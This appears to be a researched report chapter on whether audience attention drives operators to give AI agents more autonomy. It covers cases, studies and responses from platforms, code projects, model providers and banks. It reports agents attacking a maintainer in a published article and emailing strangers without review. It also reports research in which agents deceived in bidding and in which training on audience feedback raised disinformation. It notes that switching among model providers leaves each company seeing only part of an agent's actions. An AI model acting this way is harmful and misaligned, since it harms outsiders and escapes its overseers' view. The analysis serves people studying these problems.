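On 7 September 2026 N3on, a 22-year-old who streams on Twitch's rival Kick, announced on X that he had done his "last stream as a human being". He called himself the "first AI streamer in the world" and promised that the stream would never end. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reproduces the post, which named OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and Higgsfield, a company that makes AI video tools. X users attached a correction pointing out that the AI streamer Neuro-sama had been streaming since December 2022.

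N3on answered his critics on a stream the same day. "First off, it's not AI," he said, adding that he was still live every day and that the new feed gave people something to watch when he wasn't. Taken literally, "it's not AI" contradicts his announcement and the stream's label. He may have meant that his own streams were still real, but he didn't explain. The Publish Press reports that he had properly disclosed that the feed was fully AI-generated and that the partnership with Higgsfield was paid.

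It's also unclear whether an agent was involved. N3on had asked viewers not to make him do anything that could land him in jail, which implied that they could direct the AI version. One viewer described pre-made clips that changed every 15 to 30 seconds and didn't react to the chat. Net Influencer's *Streamer N3on Described His 24/7 AI Stream as ‘Innovative’* notes that nobody had corroborated this account and that neither company had published details of the stream. If the viewer was right, nothing in the stream was making decisions, and the announcement overstated its autonomy.

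It was also close to harmless. The AI version walked around a generated New York, so it couldn't bother real passers-by. The risk fell on N3on's subscribers, who had paid to watch a person, and on N3on himself, whose reputation suffered. The YouTube commentator MoistCr1tikal thought the motive was obviously money and that fans would have forgiven N3on for admitting it.

Yet the recording quickly became the most viewed of his last 20 streams, and the sponsor paid him a fee of unknown size. He also gave a reason unrelated to that day's audience, saying, "If I don't do it, someone else is going to do it." A streamer who wants to be first has to try something before anyone knows whether it works. The long-term reward could be larger than one fee. In January the TikTok star Khaby Lame sold his company in an all-stock deal worth $975 million that included his AI likeness, according to Fortune (2026).

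The sponsor mattered here at least as much as the viewers. Higgsfield sells AI video, so it gains when a famous streamer appears to have handed over his channel, even if many of his fans hate the result. APH Networks' *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money* says other creators shared what looked like screenshots of offers from PR firms working for the company. Two weeks after N3on's announcement, OpenAI's *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra* presented Higgsfield as a model customer. *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* (Angelo, 2026) reported that in October the company launched an updated tool that lets anyone put an invented character into existing videos.

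## Whether the audience causes the autonomy

Vedal, N3on and Nik Pash all made money from an audience, but that doesn't show that the audience changed how much they let an AI do. It could have done so in two ways. An operator who has just received a lot of views may loosen control to get more. In that case, the AI's permissions should grow after the attention arrives, which outsiders can sometimes check. An operator with no audience may also hand over permissions in the hope of attracting one. The permissions then exist from the start, and the only evidence is usually what operators say about their motives.

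Ten of the cases since 2023 compare as follows.

| Case | Grants | Attention income | Did permissions grow after attention came? | How much autonomy was real? | Who bore the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HustleGPT | Open-ended goal; a person spent the money | Followers, entry fees, backers' money | No | Almost none, openly | Backers |
| ChaosGPT | All except money | About 2,600 followers; earnings unknown | No sign of it | Unproven | Almost nobody |
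| Truth Terminal | Money, account and tools, with some human control | $50,000 grant, donated tokens worth millions | Yes (wallets, later a foundation), but Ayrey also added a filter | Mixed | Late buyers of GOAT |
| AI Village | All except money | Funding from donors | No, Sage restored review | High, according to the logs | Strangers who received emails |
| Andon Labs' shops | All five in part; people handle some decisions | Publicity for the company | Yes, from a vending machine to a shop with staff | Partial | Suppliers, officials, some applicants |
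| Agents on Moltbook | Accounts, tools, open-ended goal, often no review | Little for most owners | Yes, for owners who joined because of the publicity | Disputed | Mostly owners and token buyers |
| MJ Rathbun | Accounts, tools, no review | None known | No, but the operator left it running | Probably high | Scott Shambaugh |
| Lobstar Wilde | All five | Trading fees | No, Pash had already granted everything | Probably high | Token buyers |
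| iLands agents | A budget, accounts, tools, open-ended goal, no review | New users, a few sales | Unclear | High, according to the company | Strangers who received emails |
| Neuro-sama | Accounts and tools, with automatic filters | Subscriptions | Yes, gradually, but Vedal also tightened the filters | High in live conversation, low elsewhere | Few people beyond offended viewers |

The pattern across the ten cases is weak. Permissions grew after the attention in four of them, and in two of those four the operator also tightened control in other ways. Sage only tightened control.

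AI Village, Andon Labs, iLands and MJ Rathbun's operator all ran agents that harmed outsiders, and none of them is known to have earned anything from a memecoin. All of these agents could write to or about strangers without anyone reading the text first. Attention income therefore seems to be a poor guide to harm to outsiders, and unreviewed writing to or about strangers a better one.

### What each explanation predicts

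If attention causes the autonomy, we would expect operators to prefer permissions that an audience can see, and to add new ones when interest fades. Andon Labs fits this pattern fairly well, since it opened bigger shops after the vending machine became boring. Evan Ratliff's podcast fits too, because he had his agents supervise a human intern when the series needed a next step.

If token profit is the motive, an operator who receives creator fees should want an agent that posts constantly and starts arguments, and should care less whether it does anything well. Lobstar Wilde behaved like this, but Pash had granted its permissions before strangers launched the token. Truth Terminal is a counterexample, because Andy Ayrey filtered out crypto accounts while its fortune depended on them.

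People motivated by curiosity would likely loosen control even when nobody is watching and they can't take credit. Ayrey's evenings with Claude and MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator fit this pattern, and Pash's own explanation was that he had got bored. People motivated by research would likely publish their records and grant only the permissions their research question requires. AI Village fits this only in part, since its research didn't require letting agents send emails without review.

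The convenience explanation is the most testable. It predicts that people often stop reviewing an agent's actions in private, and that experience matters more than fame. Programmers who use Claude Code rarely have an audience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. 62% of users have bypassed the checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

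People working without an audience have also come to supervise agents less. From August to December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3. So a public operator who loosens control over several months might have done so without an audience.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Having an audience was not among these factors, which is unsurprising in a study of office work. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 512,876 packages of instructions for agents and found no link between a project's popularity on GitHub and instructions that loosen human oversight.

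Convenience explains why people stop approving actions and why they connect an assistant to their email, but it can't explain all five grants. Telling an agent to destroy humanity doesn't save anyone time, and neither does giving it $50,000 and an X account to mock beggars with. The cases make more sense if different grants have different causes. Attention, or the hope of it, probably most influences the choice of goal and the decision to give the agent public accounts, while convenience better explains why nobody checks what the agent then does. The combination is riskier than either alone, because an operator can choose a provocative goal to please an audience and then skip the review out of laziness.

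### The case that attention only selects

A skeptic can accept all of this and still argue that attention affects only which experiments become famous, not how operators set them up. Thousands of people run agents with broad permissions for private reasons. Most of these agents do nothing memorable, but a few do something strange or harmful, and those are the ones people hear about.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading a sample of famous agents could be. Suppose that 25% of all agents run without review, about the share of Claude Code sessions that start that way. Suppose also that an unreviewed agent is nine times as likely to become famous as a reviewed one (an invented figure). The share of famous agents that run without review is then

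0.25 × 9 / (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1) = 75%.

Anyone who studied only famous agents would find three unreviewed agents for every reviewed one, even if no operator had changed a setting to please an audience.

Several cases fit this account. MJ Rathbun had no known audience until it attacked Shambaugh, and Summer Yue's story spread only after OpenClaw had deleted her inbox. By September iLands had more than 27,000 agents, a handful of which made the news. *Agents of Chaos* also reports striking failures on private servers with no public audience.

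But selection doesn't explain people who acted because of what they had seen. Yohei Nakajima tried to automate the whole process after he noticed the HustleGPT trend. Some owners sent their agents to Moltbook because of the screenshots, and Freysa's players paid for a contest in which no human could veto the result. Selection also becomes an incentive once operators learn which experiments get noticed, because anyone who wants an audience can copy those experiments.

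The skeptic is therefore probably right about most unreviewed agents, including some of the most harmful, but wrong about those whose operators set out to attract an audience. The table can't show what share of agents falls into each group, because it includes none that stayed obscure.

### What likes and shares do to people

There is better evidence about how audiences affect ordinary social media users, though it concerns what they post, not what they let software do. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They tested whether the likes and shares on a person's outraged tweets one day predicted how much outrage that person expressed the next. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they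 had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

When feedback on outrage doubled, outrage the next day was 2% to 3% higher. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting for longer. If each further doubling raised outrage by the same percentage, a thousandfold increase in feedback would raise it by roughly 22% to 34%, but this estimate goes well beyond what the study measured.

Since these data couldn't establish a cause, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a feed of 12 tweets, then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants learned to choose them more often.

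The feed also affected participants' choices. When three quarters of its tweets expressed outrage, the odds that a participant chose outrage on the first trial, before receiving any likes, were about five to one. This second result may be more relevant to AI agents, because people setting up their first agent have no feedback to learn from but have seen which agents other people share.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) studied how quickly people post, using about 1.05 million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They compared people posting to animals pressing a lever for food, which press faster when food has been plentiful. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn from likes explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning.

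When people had recently received many likes, they waited 18% less time before posting again on Instagram, or about eight hours less, and 8% to 18% less on the forums. In an experiment, researchers changed how many likes 176 people received while posting memes for 25 minutes. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. People with more followers responded less to each like.

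Faster posting might indirectly affect review, even though speed is not itself a risk. If the gaps between posts shrink by 18%, the number of posts rises by about 22%, and so does the amount of reading for an operator who checks every draft. Some operators would presumably start skipping drafts.

Both studies concern small acts that people repeat hundreds of times. An operator may give an agent a wallet only once, so likes have little chance to reinforce that decision. The findings probably apply better to repeated decisions, such as which of a model's drafts to publish or whether to leave a dubious post up.

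### Risks taken for an audience that didn't exist yet

On 26 June 2017, in Minnesota, Monalisa Perez fired a .50-caliber handgun at an encyclopedia that her boyfriend, Pedro Ruiz, was holding in front of his chest. Ruiz had persuaded her to do it for a YouTube video. He believed the book would stop the bullet, but it went through and killed him. According to BBC's *Going viral*, their three-year-old child and nearly 30 other people were watching. ABS-CBN's *Woman who shot boyfriend dead in YouTube stunt jailed 6 months* (2018) reports that a judge later sentenced Perez to six months in prison.

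The couple's earlier videos showed family life and mild pranks, such as a doughnut dusted with baby powder. Tubefilter (2017) reported that the channel had 300 subscribers and 3,000 views. In The Ringer's *Despite appearances, this isn’t a morality tale about internet fame* (2017), Ruiz's aunt says she asked him why he would use a gun, and he answered, "Because, we want more viewers."

So Ruiz was hoping for a large audience, not responding to one that had rewarded his earlier risks. The BBC describes the wider incentive. YouTube had made it easier in 2012 for ordinary users to earn a share of advertising money, and its 12 highest earners made $70.5 million between them in the year to June 2016. The visible success of a few people can encourage many others who will earn almost nothing.

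Other people have died or taken extreme risks for online attention. In 2011, an Australian named Acton Beale fell to his death from a seventh-floor balcony while "planking", or lying flat in an unusual place for a photograph. A Russian named Alexander Chernikov set his trousers on fire and jumped off a nine-story building into snow, and millions of people watched the video.

The Ringer attributes the shooting mainly to the recklessness and ignorance of youth, and considers social media an accelerant. It points out that the writer William S. Burroughs killed his common-law wife in a game of "William Tell" long before YouTube existed. The case also has the selection problem, because couples who filmed harmless pranks and gave up didn't make the news. After the shooting, the couple's videos went from a few hundred views to tens or hundreds of thousands each, and the last one passed a million.

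The case shows that the hope of an audience can be enough to make somebody take a serious risk, but not how often it does. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because their operators differ from Ruiz in two ways. They have less to fear, since he risked his own life and they often risk a stranger's time or reputation. But they can also more easily attract an audience without taking the risk, because the audience can't see whether anyone approved a post.

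### Pretending instead of taking the risk

Even stunt videos are often fake, which lets the performers get attention without the danger. The Independent's *Woman asked to shoot her boyfriend for YouTube fame* mentions many YouTube pranks that seem to end in injury or with somebody pulling a gun, most of which appear to be acted.

Li reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most viral Moltbook screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. If viewers can't tell these from screenshots of real agent posts, more attention may produce more stories about independent agents without making any agent more independent.

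The model of how operators choose predicts that they will fake autonomy mainly where faking is hard to detect, and the cases roughly fit this. The clearest fakes were screenshots and earnings claims, while Freysa, Alpha Arena and Neuro-sama's live conversation gave more evidence that the AI was really choosing what to do.

Pretence can also lead to real autonomy. Some people connected their own agents to Moltbook after seeing screenshots, real or fake, of what other agents had supposedly written.

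### When the agent learns from the audience

An audience could also change the agent while its permissions stay the same. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The training worked as follows:

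1. A model wrote two versions of each message.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities. Each commented on both versions and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content.

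The trained models usually won more often. Qwen's social media posts, for example, beat those of the untrained version about 57.5% of the time after training with text feedback. Harmful content also increased in nine of the ten comparisons for this method:

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
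| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most dramatic figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. In one example, a source article gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model wrote 80. The models made these errors despite instructions to stay truthful.

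El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to humans, but it doesn't show that people preferred them because they were less accurate.

The experiment concerns the agent's incentives, not the operator's. Nobody gave the models more tools or removed a reviewer. In the model of the operator's choice, the result means the loss to others, *X*, can rise while autonomy, *a*, stays the same. It also suggests what might happen when an operator publishes whichever drafts get the most engagement and trains the next version on those drafts.

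Later work has looked at agents that adapt without retraining. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents bid against each other for work. The agents were deceptive more than 84% of the time before any adaptation, so competition can't be the only cause. Telling agents that deception was allowed made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help agents win.

Adaptation may change that. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a bidding experiment in which agents rewrote their own instructions, learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. An OpenClaw agent can also edit its own instructions, in SOUL.md. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents choose which meme to post on a simulated Reddit and have to state whether they put karma, ethics or low risk first. In the competitive version, they also see a live leaderboard.

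Moltbook should have been a natural test, but studies of it have produced conflicting results. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected 137,485 posts over nine days and found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, got six times as much engagement as normal ones. An agent that learned from its audience would therefore have had a reason to become more manipulative. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents did shift towards the kind of content that received upvotes. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback did not meaningfully change what agents posted. An agent on Moltbook could respond to upvotes only if its software put them into the model's input or its memory, and many owners may never have set that up.

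### Data that would settle the question

A proper test would combine two records, which nobody seems to have done. One is a weekly log of what each operator allowed an agent to do, including its spending limit, its accounts and the share of its actions that nobody approved. The other is a count of the people watching.

The most useful comparison would be between operators who became famous for a reason unrelated to the permissions they gave their agents, such as a celebrity happening to share a post, and similar operators who stayed obscure. Suppose the share of actions that agents took without approval rose from 40% to 60% among the newly famous operators, and from 40% to 50% among the obscure ones over the same months. The audience would then account for about 10 percentage points of the famous operators' increase, and the other 10 would come from whatever was leading operators in general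 to loosen control.

The timing of new permissions would help separate the explanations. If attention is the cause, permissions should jump soon after the views arrive. If convenience is the cause, they should climb steadily in both groups, and if token profit is the cause, they should follow fee income more closely than views.

Researchers could test whether attention leads operators to give agents more autonomy by comparing permission logs with view counts. AI companies hold some of the logs, and social platforms hold the view counts. Anthropic has let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR analyze roughly 250,000 Claude conversations with privacy protections. A similar arrangement might work here if operators agreed to link their public accounts. It would miss reviews that happen outside the software. It would also miss the effect of hoping for attention, because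 operators who grant permissions in that hope do so before the views arrive.

An experiment could test whether likes, or just the hope of an audience, lead people to give an agent more autonomy. Volunteers would supervise a simulated agent that submits posts for approval. The researchers would vary the likes at random, as Lindström and colleagues did, and record who switches approval off. Half the volunteers would first see a feed, as in Brady and colleagues' experiments, full of famous agents that post without approval. If those volunteers switched approval off before the first like arrived, the hope of an audience would be enough to make people give the agent more autonomy.

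## How platforms and AI companies responded

An operator's choice also depends on the companies that provide the agent's model, a place to post and sometimes a way to pay. Each can stop part of what the agent does, but none sees all of it. A social network sees the posts without the instructions behind them. A model provider can see the instructions in the requests it handles, but often doesn't know what happens afterwards. A bank may see only a login and a payment.

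### Social networks

Twitter suspended ChaosGPT's account in April 2023, after the program had made the news. It is unclear which rule the account had broken. By then the program had done little except post rude tweets. Its anonymous operator lost only a small following and could still run the program on a laptop or open another account.

Three months earlier, Twitch's ban of Neuro-sama had achieved more, because Vedal tightened his controls to keep his channel. A ban has much less effect on someone who has no name or income attached to the account.

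X's (formerly Twitter's) *Automation rules* (2026) allow automated posts "for entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes", which fairly describes what Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde published. The rules are much stricter about contacting other people. An automated account may reply to someone only if that person has clearly invited it, for example by replying to the account first. It may send one reply per interaction and must offer a way to opt out. The operator also needs X's written approval in advance to have an AI write the replies.

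X let both agents post. Much of what they did would fit the current rules because they often answered people who had written to them, though it isn't clear whether either operator ever asked for approval. X could probably have justified taking action, since the rules also prohibit automated harassment and unrequested profanity in replies, and Lobstar Wilde regularly mocked people who begged it for money.

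In February 2026, X began using software to enforce its limits on replies. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that a program using X's API, the official channel for software, can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the program's account. This stops unwanted replies before they appear, but it covers only X, and the agents from AI Village and iLands reached most of their targets by email.

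Under X's rules, an account can be permanently suspended if a program avoids the API by operating the website as a person would. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, has gone further, warning that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and any others associated with it, "even if you're just experimenting". Social Media Today also quotes him advising people to hold off on connecting agents for now, or to use the API if it's critical. With that exception for the API, his warning is mostly consistent with the written rules, but an operator who had read only one of the two could easily misunderstand what X allows.

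In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies, according to Search Engine Journal. Even so, by October iLands was counting thousands of its agents as active on X. This means that large numbers of agents could still operate there, but it doesn't prove that the crackdown failed, because iLands' agents may have been following the rules.

X also uses labels. Its *Developer Agreement* requires any automated account that uses the API to display the word "Automated" on its profile. According to X's *About automated account labels*, turning on the label also links the account to the human-run account of whoever manages it. The label helps readers who might mistake an agent for a person. But with a famous agent, readers more often wonder whether a person wrote or chose the posts, which the label can't show. It may even make exaggerated claims of autonomy more convincing.

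Moltbook had more power over its agents than X did, because the agents regularly fetched instructions from it. It could have used those instructions to tell every connected agent not to follow strangers' links, but it struggled even with spam. Platformer argues that no mainstream social network had given attackers an open channel for putting malware on its users' devices. Moltbook also could not have told a victim much about an agent's owner because, as Shambaugh noted, joining required only an unverified X account.

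### Code projects and GitHub

Matplotlib already had a rule about human involvement when the agent MJ Rathbun offered its code, according to Shambaugh's account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The rule kept the code out, but it couldn't prevent the agent from attacking Shambaugh for enforcing it. The agent published its article on its own website, where matplotlib had no authority.

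Matplotlib's written AI policy has become stricter. Its *Contributing guide* once asked people to be wary of posting AI-written comments and to make sure they could explain any change they had made with AI's help. Matplotlib now forbids agents from opening issues (reports of bugs or ideas), submitting code or commenting, and tells people not to use AI for problems they couldn't solve without it. Contributors must disclose any use of AI, and the project may ban people who harm it through irresponsible use or report them to GitHub. It is unclear whether the attack prompted any of these changes. NumPy, another widely used Python library, has an *AI Policy* that also requires contributors to understand, explain and disclose AI-written code.

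These rules give maintainers a reason to reject requests quickly. They don't reduce the number of requests unless operators or their agents read them, so a volunteer still has to notice when an agent is breaking them.

GitHub can do more, because it runs the accounts. Its *Terms of Service* require a human to create every account, but they permit "machine accounts", which a person sets up to run automated tasks. That person must supply a valid email address, but not a real name, and is responsible for whatever the machine does. Under these terms, someone is responsible for an agent like MJ Rathbun, but GitHub may not know who that person is.

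When journalists asked GitHub about the case, a spokesperson pointed to these terms. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) adds that GitHub didn't specify whether an account's owner has to answer inquiries or take part in any complaints process beyond the existing system for reporting abuse. The article was gone from the agent's website by the time The Register wrote about it, although a copy was still in GitHub's records. The Register couldn't tell whether the agent, its operator or GitHub had removed it. The account later went quiet, and it's also unclear which of the three was responsible.

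Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account, which was unusual for a victim but sensible. Deleting it immediately, as a platform might out of caution, would have made it much harder to tell whether a person was posing as the agent.

GitHub also gave projects new controls during 2026:

- From February, a project can turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026).
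- From June, it can cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) notes that drafts don't count and that projects can exempt people they trust.
- Later in June, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) extended the collaborators-only option to issues, including those that people create through Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant.

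GitHub had already been discussing the flood of poor contributions with maintainers before the attack on Shambaugh, so the February controls were almost certainly not a response to it, though they arrived within two days of it. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), Ashley Wolf, who directs its open source programs, explains that AI has made contributions much easier to produce but no easier to review. Wolf acknowledges that restrictions can hurt well-meaning beginners, which is why GitHub lets each project decide whether to use them.

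In matplotlib's case, a collaborators-only setting would have kept MJ Rathbun from submitting its code, and perhaps prevented the quarrel, but it would also have shut out the human beginners for whom Shambaugh had written the task. A cap on open requests wouldn't have helped, because one request was enough to start the dispute. The cap also applies to each project separately, so an agent limited to one open request per project can still have 500 open across 500 projects.

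heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* finds it contradictory that GitHub should complain about this flood when its parent company, Microsoft, is one of the technology industry's biggest promoters of AI. That is a fair criticism of GitHub's position, though it doesn't make the controls less useful to an overworked volunteer.

### Model providers

A model provider can refuse a request or close a customer's account. In January 2025, OpenAI closed the account of an engineer known as STS 3D, who had connected a rifle on a motorized mount to one of its voice services. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a video in which he says, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," and the rifle swings around and fires what appeared to be blanks at the walls. The video went viral on Reddit.

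Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes OpenAI's statement that it "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and told the developer to stop. According to the fuller quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025), the company did so before it received the reporter's inquiry. The statement doesn't show whether OpenAI found the rifle in its own records or on Reddit.

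This was also an easy case because the engineer used one company's service for something that was plainly a weapon, and he published the evidence himself. He gave the firing orders, so the rifle was much less autonomous than most of the agents in this history.

The email to Rob Pike would have been much harder for a provider to catch, because nothing in its text was dangerous. The problem was that he hadn't agreed to receive it. The operator, Sage, eventually changed its agents' instructions.

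MJ Rathbun's operator made detection even harder by switching between several companies' models. Suppose an agent deals with a rejection in four sessions, one each to read the decision, look up the maintainer, write an article and publish it. If the operator picks one of three companies at random for each session, the chance that a single company handles all four is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 4%. Otherwise, each company sees at most three of the steps, and looking up a programmer's public work or uploading a blog post is ordinary on its own.

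The real gap may be smaller, because the harness sends the model a record of the session with every request, so a company that takes over halfway through also receives what happened earlier. But it doesn't necessarily see what the agent did the day before, or how often the operator has told the agent not to ask for advice.

A model that refused to write the attack would stop it even with this partial view. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse if someone asked for such an attack on their websites. That is plausible for a blunt request, but the agent's model instead received a long record of a technical dispute, along with instructions to push back and have strong opinions. Nobody knows which company's model wrote the article, so nobody can say whose safeguards failed.

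Cutting off an account also has limited effect. Shambaugh points out that the large companies' restrictions don't apply to open models on people's personal computers. An operator who loses access to one commercial model can switch to another, or to an open one, and keep the agent's SOUL.md, memory and other accounts.

### Banks and token sites

US banks have been less welcoming to agents than X or GitHub. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that large banks were finding agents they hadn't authorized inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had shared a password, which most banks' rules prohibit even if the customer wants the agent there. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them.

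The banks' main difficulty is that an agent with a customer's password can look just like the customer. One executive told Mills that it was hard to tell agents apart, or to tell an agent that a customer had authorized from one that had broken in. Some agents had contacted call centers or seemed to act without the user's instructions. Most of these accounts came from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The accounts and the bank's statement could both be true, since an agent that a customer authorized isn't necessarily rogue.

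Most banks already offer read-only access or are moving towards it, so that an agent can see an account balance but can't spend the money. The bank's software enforces this limit. An agent with read-only access can still do useful work such as budgeting, which apps like Quicken have done for years.

None of this would have affected Lobstar Wilde or Truth Terminal, whose money never had to pass through a bank account. The sites that launch and trade memecoins are best placed to slow them down. But a site that earns a share of every trade, as Virtuals does, would lose income by refusing a token like RATHBUN.

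Some crypto projects reward supporters for posting about them. Bier has been trying to end this practice on X, according to Social Media Today. Fewer paid posts could reduce memecoin trading even if the launch sites do nothing.

### Before the harm or after the publicity

The responses differ a good deal in what had already happened when they arrived.

| Response | Harm by then | Publicity by then |
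|---|---|---|
| Twitch bans Neuro-sama, January 2023 | Offensive remarks on air | Almost 100,000 followers |
| Twitter suspends ChaosGPT, April 2023 | Rude tweets | News coverage |
| OpenAI cuts off the rifle's maker, January 2025 | None reported | A viral video |
| Moltbook secures its database, February 2026 | Exposed keys and private messages | The forum's most famous week |
| GitHub offers limits on pull requests, February 2026 | Hours of wasted reviewing | Complaints from maintainers |
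| iLands adds an unsubscribe link, September 2026 | Unwanted emails in many countries | News articles |
| Banks restrict agents, by October 2026 | Mostly feared losses | No famous case |

The banks are the clearest example of companies acting on a risk before a scandal. Matplotlib's rule also predated the attack. In both cases, the people who made the rule would have faced the consequences of not having one. Banks have to deal with customers whose money is gone, and volunteers spend evenings reviewing bad code. By contrast, Twitter lost very little when ChaosGPT was rude to people, and iLands didn't have to read its agents' emails.

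This comparison probably makes the companies look slower than they are, because it rarely makes the news when X's software blocks a reply or a model refuses to write an insult.

Late action is also a weak deterrent. In the invented example of the operator's choice, dropping review leaves the operator $3,550 better off. Even if a suspension wiped out all $5,000 of attention income, the operator would still do better on average without review unless the chance of suspension was above 71% (3,550 divided by 5,000). A suspension that comes after the operator has collected the money takes away only future income, and a one-off stunt may not have any.

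### Rewards for the same attention

While some companies restricted agents, investors and other companies rewarded the people who had made agents famous. Investors put $12 million into the company behind Auto-GPT. OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw. Meta appears to have acquired Moltbook, even though the site had exposed its users' login keys within about a week of launching.

Companies can have good reasons to hire developers like Steinberger. He had written a program that a great many people wanted, and a large company can afford security staff that a lone developer can't. Hiring the maker of a risky program may be one of the better ways to make it safer. But other developers could reasonably conclude from his hiring that releasing something popular first and securing it later is good for a career.

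Praise from AI companies was a smaller reward. In early February, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that Moltbook was the first "agent ecology" to combine scale "with the messiness of the real world". Platformer reports that he also predicted agents would soon pay humans to do tasks, which Lobstar Wilde was doing within weeks. Clark was analyzing Moltbook more than advertising it, but his comments were still a strong endorsement of a new forum.

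Social networks are in a more awkward position because they pay users for attracting attention and later have to police how they do it. X's Rewards Program, for example, gave someone a reason to spread Juanito Bravo's invented earnings. PiunikaWeb expects X's block on automated replies to end the "Reply Guy" strategy, in which people earned money by having software answer other people's posts. If it does, the block will reduce operators' potential gains as well as restrict their agents.

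The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties for reports of real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had spent two years dealing with worthless AI-written reports. He told The Register that he thought they came from people forwarding a chatbot's output, not from agents acting alone. Ending the bounties was meant to remove the financial incentive for such reports, but it also ended payments to honest researchers.

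## Which rules or norms would help

Companies mostly acted after an agent had made the news, and a suspension that late does an operator little harm. People who want a better approach disagree about where to start. Some would rely on existing law. Others want operators to adopt voluntary norms, governments to impose duties on platforms and AI companies, or developers to stop building the most autonomous agents.

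### The case for no new rules

Public experiments have so far taught people how agents fail while doing fairly little harm. The worst harm to an outsider in the best-documented cases was an insulting article, and most of the money people lost belonged to speculators. Anyone who followed the news learned that an agent may give away its whole balance, publish its passwords or lie to a charity. If rules had stopped these experiments, the same failures might just have happened where nobody was watching. Vedal and Sage both tightened their controls without any new law.

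This position also depends on somebody already being responsible. In a comment on Schneier's post about MJ Rathbun, Daniel Feenberg compares AI to a typewriter, which can't take responsibility for anything, and concludes that any blame belongs to the human. If courts accept this principle, there is less need for new rules, though Feenberg wasn't arguing against them.

The lessons haven't spread very well, though. AI Village's agents emailed charities in bulk in the autumn of 2025 and programmers at Christmas, and iLands' agents were emailing journalists in September 2026. The burden of these mistakes fell on the people who received the emails rather than on the operators who needed to learn from them.

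### Negligence and defamation

Victims can't sue the agent itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this a bedrock principle of American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and argues that a user who gave only a general prompt may not be directly liable either. Victims can instead try to show that the operator was careless. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis of a bill on AI defenses (California Legislature, 2025).

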